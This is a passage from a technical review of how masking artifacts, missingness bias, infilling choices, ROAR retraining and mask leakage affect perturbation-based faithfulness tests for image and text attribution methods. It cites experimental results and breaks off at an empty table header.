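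Removing information can also raise accuracy, contrary to the assumption that it never does. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of intact ImageNet pictures, and covering a distracting object can correct some of these errors. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) reports a related case, in which blurring a box around a truck's back bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Brocki and Chung later found that masking evidence against a class raises its logit, which is also hard to reconcile with the assumption.

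If such gains occur while the tester masks the lowest-ranked pixels, they hide part of the artifact. Suppose artifacts add 1.5 to *U* and removing distracting content subtracts 0.5. The tester measures a *U* of 1.0 and wrongly concludes that artifacts account for at most 1.0. This error is probably modest in the 2022 experiment because all four methods produced unsigned maps, which rank strong counter-evidence among the most important pixels. With signed maps, LIF masking removes the counter-evidence first, so treating *U* as an upper limit on the artifact would be much less safe.

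Even a correct limit applies only to the average over many images. An average artifact of 1 percentage point could mean that the mask alone causes one image in a hundred to be misclassified, or that artifacts affect many more images but cause errors on some and correct them on others. The steps of the derivation hold only on average, so Brocki and Chung's method can't establish how much of the fall for a single image is an artifact.

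### Masks that exploit the network

Fong and Vedaldi found that artifacts can dominate when a computer searches for a mask that lowers the output. Their method produces an explanation by finding the smallest deletion that stops a network from recognising an object. Each pixel has a mask value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent adjusts these values to minimise

λ × amount deleted + class probability of the masked image

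where λ sets the penalty for deleting more of the image. Nothing in this formula requires the mask to cover the object.

On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the search often found other ways to lower the probability. It drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one picture and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky in another, which contained a pole. The network no longer recognised either picture correctly. The second error is hard to explain as a loss of evidence, since the pole was still visible. According to Fong and Vedaldi, noise and constant colours trigger such artifacts more easily than blur because they can create sharp contrasts.

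To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi kept fine patterns out of the masks. They optimised a grid of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and moved the mask by a few pixels at random during the search. They then simplified the finished masks further and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The class probability fell quickly whether the masked regions were replaced with blur, noise or a constant colour, although the search had used only blur. A pattern that exploited one kind of replacement would be unlikely to work with all three, but this result doesn't rule out a weakness shared by all three.

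Most attribution methods don't optimise their maps in this way, so the swirls are an extreme case. They matter for perturbation tests because any mask that lowers the output quickly gets a good deletion score. A map that highlighted the right patches of sky could score very well without showing anything about the pole. Schinagl and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by training on regions.

### Masks that resemble a class

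A mask can also mislead a network without any optimisation, because its shape or colour may count as evidence for some class. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021), Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that the artefacts of altered images sometimes matter when one analyses a trained network, although researchers often assume that they harm only training. They also conclude that common measures of a network's robustness to occlusion (covering parts of an image) are biased, and propose a fairer alternative, iOcclusion.

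The bias arises partly because black patches can shift a network's predictions towards a particular class. If a network associates straight black edges with trucks, for example, a black square on a cat may change the prediction to "truck", while the same square on a truck leaves the prediction unchanged. The MIF curve would then fall early for cats and stay high for trucks, even if the explanations were equally good for both. A network without this association would seem more robust to occlusion, although it might be no better at using the visible part of an image.

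In this example, the artifact lowers accuracy for cats but keeps it higher than it would otherwise be for trucks. Averaging over all classes would partly cancel the two effects. For trucks, the fall in accuracy caused by lost information is larger than the observed fall, so it exceeds the upper end of Brocki and Chung's interval.

### Why fidelity scores differ between text classifiers

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and replaced its words, in order of importance, with a placeholder for unknown words. The classifier's probability of "positive" fell from 0.99 to 0.72 after they masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". It then rose to 0.86 when they masked "The", and to 0.95 when they masked "and", which left only "words". Neither "The" nor "and" is evidence against a positive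 review, so the rise back towards the original answer is almost certainly an artifact.

Crothers and colleagues compared eight classifiers, one built on the language model BERT and one on RoBERTa for each of four tasks. They used integrated gradients to rank the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text, then masked them from the highest score down until the predicted class changed. The fidelity score is one minus the average share of tokens masked by that point. If the class of a ten-token text changes after three tokens are masked, the text scores 0.7. If the class never changes, the text scores zero, however good the explanation is.

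| Task | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Class never changed, BERT | Class never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49.1% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 30.4% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Toxic comments on Civil Comments | 10.3% | 5.0% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 67.8% | 72.2% | 5.5% | 14.0% |

The two classifiers for Wikipedia comments had similar F1 scores (a measure of classification quality), 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. An earlier study had taken lower fidelity scores as a sign that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

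The last two columns suggest a different explanation. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are inoffensive, and masking words in an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its answer for 86% of comments, as it should. BERT changed its answer for 91%, so it must have switched most of the inoffensive comments to "toxic" at some point.

Because unchanged comments count as 100% masked, the averages imply that the comments that changed class did so after about 67% of tokens were masked for BERT, but only 16% for RoBERTa. BERT's higher score therefore comes largely from how it responds to comments that are mostly placeholders. RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably better, and Crothers and colleagues describe it as resilience to an attack that removes words.

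To check whether masked texts were unfamiliar to the networks, Crothers and colleagues compared the networks' representations of texts before and after masking. They averaged the outputs of the second-to-last layer to get 768 numbers per text, then located the centre of the intact texts. As they masked more tokens, the representations moved away from this centre and became more alike. Masking just two tokens moved the representations of film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, far from those of intact reviews. Masking two tokens made little difference to Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97, but changing their predicted class usually required masking far more.

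A review that loses its key adjective should have a different representation, so distance alone doesn't prove that the output is wrong. Crothers and colleagues therefore say only that leaving the training distribution may have caused the class changes. The inoffensive comments are stronger evidence because their correct answer is known and the network's output moved away from it.

Further training did not make the scores easier to compare. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on a mixture of ordinary texts and adversarial ones, with words or characters altered by an attacker. For BERT on Civil Comments, the fidelity score on ordinary texts rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack. On film reviews, it stayed between 45.4% and 49.9%. The adversarial texts contained changed wording instead of placeholders, so the training covered masked texts poorly, and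 there was little reason to expect it to make responses to them consistent.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that fidelity scores can't show which of two networks is more interpretable, but remain useful for comparing explanations of the same network. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because they used only one attribution method. The two-feature example showed that artifacts can reverse a ranking within one network. Brocki and Chung's intervals suggest that this doesn't happen for their four methods under moderate blurring, provided their assumptions hold. The first conclusion also applies to comparisons between a network and its retrained version.

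### Disagreement among image measures

Artifacts could also be one reason why different fidelity measures favour different explanations. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, applied a range of measures to more than a dozen attribution methods, using 256 correctly classified images from each of eight collections. Most of the measures correlated only weakly with each other. The researchers think this is because the measures capture different properties of an attribution map.

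They were aware of the OOD problem and masked at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test to limit it. But they write that its exact impact on the scores is unclear, and their experiment doesn't separate it from real differences between the measures. Changing the replacement value within a measure made less difference than changing the measure, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. This makes it less likely that artifacts specific to one replacement value explain most of the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out artifacts that all masked images share.

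A comparison by Gevaert and colleagues points to the kind of problem that Fong and Vedaldi found. They ran one test that deleted single pixels and another that deleted whole segments, with each image divided into about 100 segments. They note that a method that finds the few pixels that disturb the network most could do well on the pixel test but badly on the segment test. Methods with fine-grained maps did tend to do well on different measures from methods with coarse maps. Some of the fine-grained maps may highlight disruptive pixels, but others may highlight small details that the network really used.

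Gevaert and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is identical for every image and 0 if it is random. Alpha was low for most measures, and insertion had one of the lowest values. The early steps of their insertion test use almost blank images, which are very different from the images the network was trained on. Artifacts would explain the inconsistency, but so would attribution methods that work better on some images than on others.

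## How much depends on what replaces the removed pixels

A tester can look for a removal method that disturbs the network less, instead of retraining it. Most replacements involve the same compromise as blur, since a mild one may leave part of the hidden content in the image and a strong one makes the image look unnatural.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over superpixels, the small regions into which an algorithm divides a picture. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour changed the network's output less than filling them all with the same colour, whichever colour that was. The gap grew as the superpixels became smaller, since a picture made of many small average-coloured regions is a coarse copy of the original. Blurring also preserves some information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues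 (2022) could still roughly tell what ImageNet pictures showed after blurring them completely. Blurred patches still disrupted a ResNet-50, though less than flat colours did.

A replacement that lowers the output less than another may create weaker artifacts, or it may hide less information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* treats the small change in output when average colours replace the pixels as a failure to hide information. By contrast, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treat a high remaining probability as a sign that the masked images are reliable.

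To score reliability, they remove superpixels in random order, plot the probability of the original class, and take the area under the curve. They tried five replacements: the dataset's average colour, a colour from the same image, content from a random training image, surrounding pixels extended into the gap by a classical algorithm, and realistic content generated by a diffusion model. The score's interquartile range averaged 0.188 when they varied the replacement, 0.074 when they varied the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

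The replacement also changed which attribution method ranked first. With content from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first on the MIF curves, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then a simple gradient map. With the diffusion model, integrated gradients ranked last on the MIF curves. In both cases, integrated gradients had the opposite rank on the LIF curves.

Like Brocki and Chung, Blücher and colleagues recommend measuring the area between the two curves. This measure gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of masking. It cancels any artifact that depends only on how much of the image is masked, but not necessarily one that depends on the mask's position or shape, so the rankings could be consistent and still all share the same error.

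### Painting in a plausible guess

The reference output that Covert and colleagues derived is an average over all plausible fillings of the hidden area. Generative infilling approximates this average with a second network trained to complete pictures. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2019) used a network called CA-GAN, which fills a gap with texture that matches the surroundings.

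Chang and colleagues masked random pixels in 1,000 pictures, filled the gaps in six ways and recorded a ResNet's probability for the correct class. The probability stayed higher with CA-GAN and another generative network than with a flat colour, blur, noise or the average of nearby pixels. They reasoned that random masking should not remove the object, so a good filling should preserve the prediction. However, a generative network that redrew the object would also keep the probability high.

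Suppose a dog's face is removed from a picture, and what remains is compatible with a dog in 60% of cases and a cat in 40%. The classifier outputs 0.99 for "dog" if the infilling network fills in a dog's face and 0.02 if it fills in a cat's. Averaged over many fillings, the output is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.602, close to the correct 60%. A single filling gives either 0.99 or 0.02. If the infilling network always generates the more likely animal, the output is 0.99 every time, and the dog's face looks unimportant however much the classifier relied on it.

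Blücher and colleagues point out this bias towards whichever class the infilling network generates. Averaging over several fillings might help, but the computation required grows in proportion to their number, and averaging can't correct a network that generates dogs too often. Methods that need less computation, such as noisy linear imputation, which estimates each hidden pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, are less able to generate new objects.

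One of Chang and colleagues' pictures shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The classifier recognised a goose in it with a probability of 1.000. The probability was still 0.999 when they kept only a small region selected by their method and infilled the rest. Hiding the head as well lowered it to 0.945, and hiding the body instead lowered it to 0.347. The classifier may hardly have needed the head, or CA-GAN may have replaced it with something that still suggested a goose.

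Chang and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on 1,533 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, using CA-GAN to fill in the removed pixels. They counted how many pixels they had to replace, highest score first, to weaken the prediction by a set percentage. Maps produced with CA-GAN required the fewest replacements. They acknowledge that using CA-GAN in the test as well may have favoured these maps, but maps produced with their other two context-based fillings also required fewer replacements than those produced with flat colours, blur or noise.

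Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an infilling network to three existing attribution methods. They report more plausible images and better deletion scores for all three on ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. This supports using infilling to produce attribution maps, but a tester who uses it to judge maps has to trust the infilling network as well as the network under study.

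### Five ways of removing a word

Text gives the tester more options, because a sentence can lose a word and still be a sequence of words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words (strictly, tokens):

- Attention masking leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the network from using it.
- The mask token takes the place of the removed token.
- Slicing out deletes the token, which makes the text shorter.
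- A zero vector replaces the numbers that represent the token inside the network.
- Marginalising averages the network's predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gaps.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa in the ordinary way, with ten random seeds each, on two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the fall in accuracy. At each percentage, every method removed the same tokens.

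Attention masking and the mask token disrupted the networks least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the largest margins were 2.42 points for BERT and 4.72 for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Both models' initial training on general text included mask tokens, which may explain why the mask token worked so well.

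Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar an input is to the network. The proxy works best for methods that hide a token completely. The zero vector and the mask token both remove all of the original word, so the 10.45-point accuracy gap between them must come from how BERT responds to the replacements. The gap therefore directly measures an artifact, which testers can avoid simply by choosing the better replacement. Even the best method may distort BERT's output probabilities in ways that accuracy doesn't capture.

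Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it is the closest of the five to the theoretical ideal. That advantage is little help if the language model's completions are poor, and when 80% of a sentence is missing, they may be incoherent or may introduce new evidence for the wrong class.

Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for networks trained in the ordinary way. They found counterfactual training much more effective than any choice of replacement, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared after it.

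### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Parts of an image can be deleted, much as words can be deleted from a sentence, but only if the network's architecture allows it. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 does not, because it slides small filters across a grid of numbers. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by fixed weights and adds up the results, so every position needs a value. If a black square replaces the removed pixels, a filter that detects edges responds to the square's border as it would to a real edge.

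A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token that includes the patch's position. The network can process any number of these tokens. In each self-attention layer, a token receives a weighted average of information from the others, with weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights for three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the tester drops the third patch, the other two weights become 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The layer then averages over two patches, without a made-up value for the missing one. Attention masking has the same effect because it sets the hidden token's weight to zero.

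Jain and colleagues removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping them from the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. With a random half of each image blacked out, the ResNet's predictions clustered on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions were only weakly related to the original ones. ViT-S often kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

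Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They found similar results for the ResNet with other flat colours and with random noise.

Jain and colleagues also examined how the bias affects a perturbation test, using maps from LIME. This attribution method runs a network on many randomly masked copies of an image and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. For each network, they tested its own LIME maps, maps from a copy trained with another seed, maps from the other architecture and random maps. They removed the highest-scoring patches and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same.

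All four kinds of map, including the random ones, changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. For ViT-S, its own maps had the most effect, followed by those from its copy, while the ResNet's maps and the random ones had little effect. This is the order one would expect if the test measured fidelity. Part of the ResNet's poor result may come from the maps themselves, because LIME also relies on masked images. When Jain and colleagues produced LIME maps for the ResNet with different mask colours, the maps agreed with each other barely more than random maps did.

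The comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, it was much less biased than the ResNet, and dropping the patches reduced the bias further. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

Patch dropping also works only on whole patches. If a mask covers part of a patch, the tester has to drop the whole patch, so patch dropping can't test the pixel-level detail in maps from methods such as integrated gradients.

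### Black, white and attention masking in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied only the method of removal on a single network. Their classifier, built on a vision transformer, sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They scored several kinds of attribution map on 116 test scans with four kinds of masking. After rescaling the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they used −10 as "black" and 10 as "white", both outside the range found in real scans. The third kind of masking used the lowest intensity in each scan, and the fourth was attention masking.

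The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, while Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

| Map | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
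| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008 with black masking, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The advantage was 0.077 with white, 0.153 with minimum intensity and 0.176 with attention masking.

The scores under black masking are all close to one third. A network that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would score exactly one third, because the score is an average over the three classes and the probabilities add up to one. Black patches therefore seem to have pushed the network almost immediately towards giving the same probabilities for every scan, whichever parts of the scan they covered.

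Black and attention masking both hide a patch completely, so leaked information can't explain the 0.157 difference between their random-order scores. Most of the difference is probably an artifact of the black patches, though attention masking could also make the network overconfident. Minimum intensity recovered most of Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order without changing the transformer's calculations. This suggests that part of the problem was the extreme value of −10, since black in a normalised ImageNet photograph is only about −2.

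In Poolpol and colleagues' comparison, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM ranked above Grad-SAM, and Grad-SAM above HiResCAM, under all four kinds of masking. The first two swapped places, but by no more than 0.010, well within the uncertainty. The replacement did substantially change how clearly the test separated good maps from random ones. This is a narrower effect than the one Poolpol and colleagues report, which is that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence comes from one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

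### Correcting the output afterwards

Another option is to leave the masked image alone and adjust the network's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a vision transformer that recognised a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, freezes the network and corrects its logits *z* with a linear formula, *Wz* + *b*. They choose *W* and *b* so that the corrected output for a randomly masked input matches the network's prediction for the intact input. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum.

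Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced missingness bias more than retraining or attention masking did, without lowering accuracy. Changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results. On two of the tabular datasets, the bias was worse when they used a model's built-in support for missing values, so an architecture that accepts missing inputs doesn't necessarily handle them well.

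The comparison with retraining is not quite even, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each share of masked features but retrained each network only once, hiding every feature with probability one half. Their measure of bias is also coarse, because it compares only how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If a network labels half of a set of scans "tumour" and half "healthy", then reverses every label when the scans are masked, the measured bias is zero because the class frequencies stay the same.

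A linear correction can only partly repair a perturbation test. In a two-class network with a single logit *z*, the correction is *az* + *b* with a positive *a*, so it can't change which of two masks lowers the logit more. If the test orders two maps wrongly for an image at some step, the order stays wrong after the correction. With more classes, the correction can change the order, but it can't recover evidence that the earlier layers didn't pass on.

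### What is left for retraining to fix

Retraining can show how much of the artifact a better replacement has removed. If the original network already handles missing patches properly, training it on such images should change little. Jain and colleagues retrained both of their networks with a random half of the patches removed. After retraining, the ResNet kept its predictions under masking far more often, whereas ViT-S with dropped patches behaved almost the same as the original. For this transformer, patch dropping seems to have removed most of the artifact that retraining could remove. This comparison can't detect errors that the original and retrained networks share.

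No method of replacing pixels has passed a comparable test on convolutional networks. Blur and infilling preserve more of the original prediction than flat colours do, but partly because they leave or restore some of the information that was meant to be removed. Removing fewer features also limits the damage, but it tests less of the map.

Training can greatly affect how a network handles replaced pixels, even when that was not its purpose. Blücher and colleagues covered superpixels with the average colour and compared two ResNet-50 networks. The standard one quickly lost confidence, while the other, trained on elaborately altered images, still classified heavily masked images correctly. Both received the same masked images, so the difference came from how they had learned to respond to flat patches.

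## Retraining on images masked by the explanation under test

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), a perturbation test that masks images according to an attribution map and trains a new network on them, so the network that classifies the masked test images was trained on similar ones. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it as uninformative.

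### From attribution map to new network

ROAR takes a trained network and one attribution method, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. Choose a share, such as 30%, and replace the top-scoring 30% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on the masked training images, from random starting weights.
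4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
5. Train several such networks, average their accuracies, and repeat from step 2 with other shares.

Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because its masks should have removed the pixels that identify the object. The baseline is the accuracy after masking the same share of pixels at random. With 90% of pixels masked on ImageNet, the baseline is 63.53%, so a useful map has to bring accuracy below that.

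Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. They masked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, which gives 270 combinations of scoring method, dataset and masking level. They report 540 masked datasets, which fits if training and test sets count separately. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on each of the 270 training sets, about 1,350 networks in all.

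Few researchers have the computing resources for this retraining. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five masking levels and trained three networks for each combination, 120 in total. It left out ImageNet because of the number of training runs required.

### Popular maps that did no better than chance

The methods included vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Hooker and colleagues also combined each method with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps from noisy copies of the image instead of their average. Besides random masking, they used a Sobel filter as a second control, which scores pixels by the sharpness of edges without using the network.

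All three basic methods did worse than random masking on every dataset and at every share of pixels masked, and no better than the Sobel filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random masking, and applying it to gradients and integrated gradients made them worse. But squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random masking on all three datasets. The basic methods had seemed to work without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly when Hooker and colleagues masked the pixels those methods scored highest.

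If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one noisy copy of an image and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives the pixel a score of 0, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad give it 9. Both of these methods produce the same score whenever the noisy gradients average to zero, which explains why their results were similar. Squaring a basic map without adding noise made it only slightly better than random masking, so squaring alone doesn't explain the whole improvement. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods scattered their masks over the picture. They left the reason for future research.

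These results seem to conflict with Brocki and Chung's intervals, in which vanilla gradients and integrated gradients scored above a random order on the same dataset and architecture. Part of the difference may arise because Brocki and Chung used unsigned maps, while Hooker and colleagues' unsquared maps probably ranked pixels with large negative scores last. The tests also differ in what they measure, since Brocki and Chung estimated what the original network lost, while ROAR measures what a new network can still learn from the masked images.

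### Evidence that the original network ignored

Suppose a dataset has two identical features that match a 0-or-1 label 90% of the time, and a third feature that is pure noise. The original network relies only on the first feature and guesses when it is missing. A correct map therefore gives the first feature a high score and the other two zero.

| Features removed | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after retraining |
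|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| First copy | 50% | 90% |
| Second copy | 90% | 90% |
| Noise | 90% | 90% |
| Both copies | 50% | 50% |

When the tester removes the first copy, the new network learns to use the second, so the correct map scores no better than one that ranks the noise first. If the tester removes two features, the correct map's score depends on which of its two zero-scored features the tester removes second, although the original network ignored both.

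Exact copies are an extreme case, and many networks would divide their weight between them. But the same thing can happen when an image contains different kinds of evidence for the same class. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water. A new network trained on pictures without the water can learn to recognise hulls instead, with little loss of accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features, in contrast with AOPC, which measures one particular network.

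Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy problem and propose measuring accuracy with many different shares of the input removed. A sudden drop would show that the last of a set of redundant features had been removed. This can reveal that such a set exists, but not which of its features the original network used. For models with explicit feature selection, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining, because the new model might otherwise use them and corrupt the result. They say that neural networks don't have this limitation, but a network can also ignore useful evidence without explicit feature selection.

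### An advantage for compact masks

Redundancy is especially strong between neighbouring pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. Small scattered holes remove little information because the pixels around each hole reveal roughly what was there, whereas a compact mask covering the same number of pixels can remove a whole head or wing.

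Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this effect with masks independent of any network. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, masking either random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share masked | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
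| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

At 50%, the rectangle's advantage is 43 percentage points, though neither mask contains information about what a network uses. A method can therefore beat Hooker and colleagues' baseline of random pixels just by producing compact masks. This could explain part of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects. A better control would use masks of the same shape in unrelated places, like those Brocki and Chung borrowed from other images.

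Song and colleagues then altered attribution maps without using the network, either by blurring them slightly or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. They tested nine kinds of map on three datasets at three shares, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them, and taking the highest nearby score did so in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the best methods.

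The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that altering a map without consulting the network can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score alone isn't evidence that a map reveals more about the network. Their conclusion is sound, but the improvement after blurring isn't necessarily an error, because averaging neighbouring scores in a noisy map can rank regions better even though it adds no information. The random rectangles are stronger evidence for the conclusion because they can't be a denoised version of a map.

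Song and colleagues also constructed a case in which the error is certain. The label equals one feature, and a second feature is unrelated to it. The map marks either the first or the second feature as important, depending on the network or the explanation method. After ROAR removes the marked feature, the best possible accuracy is 75% on average. With a fixed map that always marks the first feature, that accuracy falls to 50%. The fixed map gets the better score although it contains no information about any network.

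### Masks that give away the class

Training on images masked according to an explanation also creates mask leakage. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. Rong and colleagues worked out how these cues affect the score.

Their analysis uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Learning which of two equally common classes an image belongs to takes one bit. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *X* the masked image. The total information that the image and the mask provide about the class is the same whichever one looks at first:

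I(*C*; *X*) + I(*C*; *M* | *X*) = I(*C*; *M*) + I(*C*; *X* | *M*)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(*C*; *M* | *X*) is what the mask adds for someone who has already seen the masked image. Rearranging gives

I(*C*; *X*) = I(*C*; *X* | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *X*)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. Rong and colleagues want a test to measure only the first term on the right, the information that the pixels add to the mask. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third offsets the second to the extent that the masked image conceals the mask. Filling the masked pixels with a flat colour leaves the mask visible, so the third term is zero and everything that the mask reveals about the class counts towards the score.

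For example, suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, so masking leaves an empty background with a hole on one side. The remaining pixels provide no information, but the hole's position provides one bit. The retrained network uses the hole's position to classify every picture correctly, which gives the perfect map the worst possible score. If the tester fills the hole so well that nobody can find it, the third term becomes one bit and cancels the second. Accuracy then falls to 50%, which is the correct result for a perfect map.

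The amount of information about the class determines only a range for the best possible classifier's accuracy. With two equally common classes and half a bit of information, that range is 75% to 89%. A small difference in retrained accuracy therefore doesn't prove that one map removed more information than another.

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, compared with 84.5% for the same architecture on the intact photographs. Another small network could recover the masks from the masked images, identifying almost every pixel that the tester had replaced with the average colour.

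### Concealing the mask

Rong and colleagues' remove and debias (ROAD) method fills masked pixels less conspicuously and tests the original network instead of a retrained one. Its filling technique, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to make the averages harder to detect. Unlike a blur, it uses only visible pixels, so it can't reveal hidden content.

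The next table shows Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracies when they masked the pixels that integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked highest.

| Replacement | Network | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Original | 44.1% | 22.0% | 14.7% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Average colour | Retrained | 74.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear | Original | 67.7% | 54.1% | 45.6% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
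| Noisy linear | Retrained | 69.7% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 60.4% |

With the average colour, retrained accuracy is no lower at 50% than at 10%, as one might expect if the network were using the mask to identify the class. It is also 5 to 8 percentage points higher than with linear filling. The linear version can't contain more information, because filling in the visible holes in the average-colour version produces it. The gap is therefore probably due mostly to leakage from the mask, although linear filling might also make the remaining evidence harder to learn.

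Leakage raises accuracy in both masking orders, which makes a map look worse on the MIF curve and better on the LIF curve. With average-colour filling, SmoothGrad was therefore the worst of four versions of integrated gradients on the retrained MIF curve and the best on the LIF curve. With linear filling, it was the best on both.

Rong and colleagues checked whether this held more widely by ranking eight attribution methods and computing the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated the experiment on Food101, training over 1,000 networks for it.

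| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food101, average colour | Food101, noisy linear |
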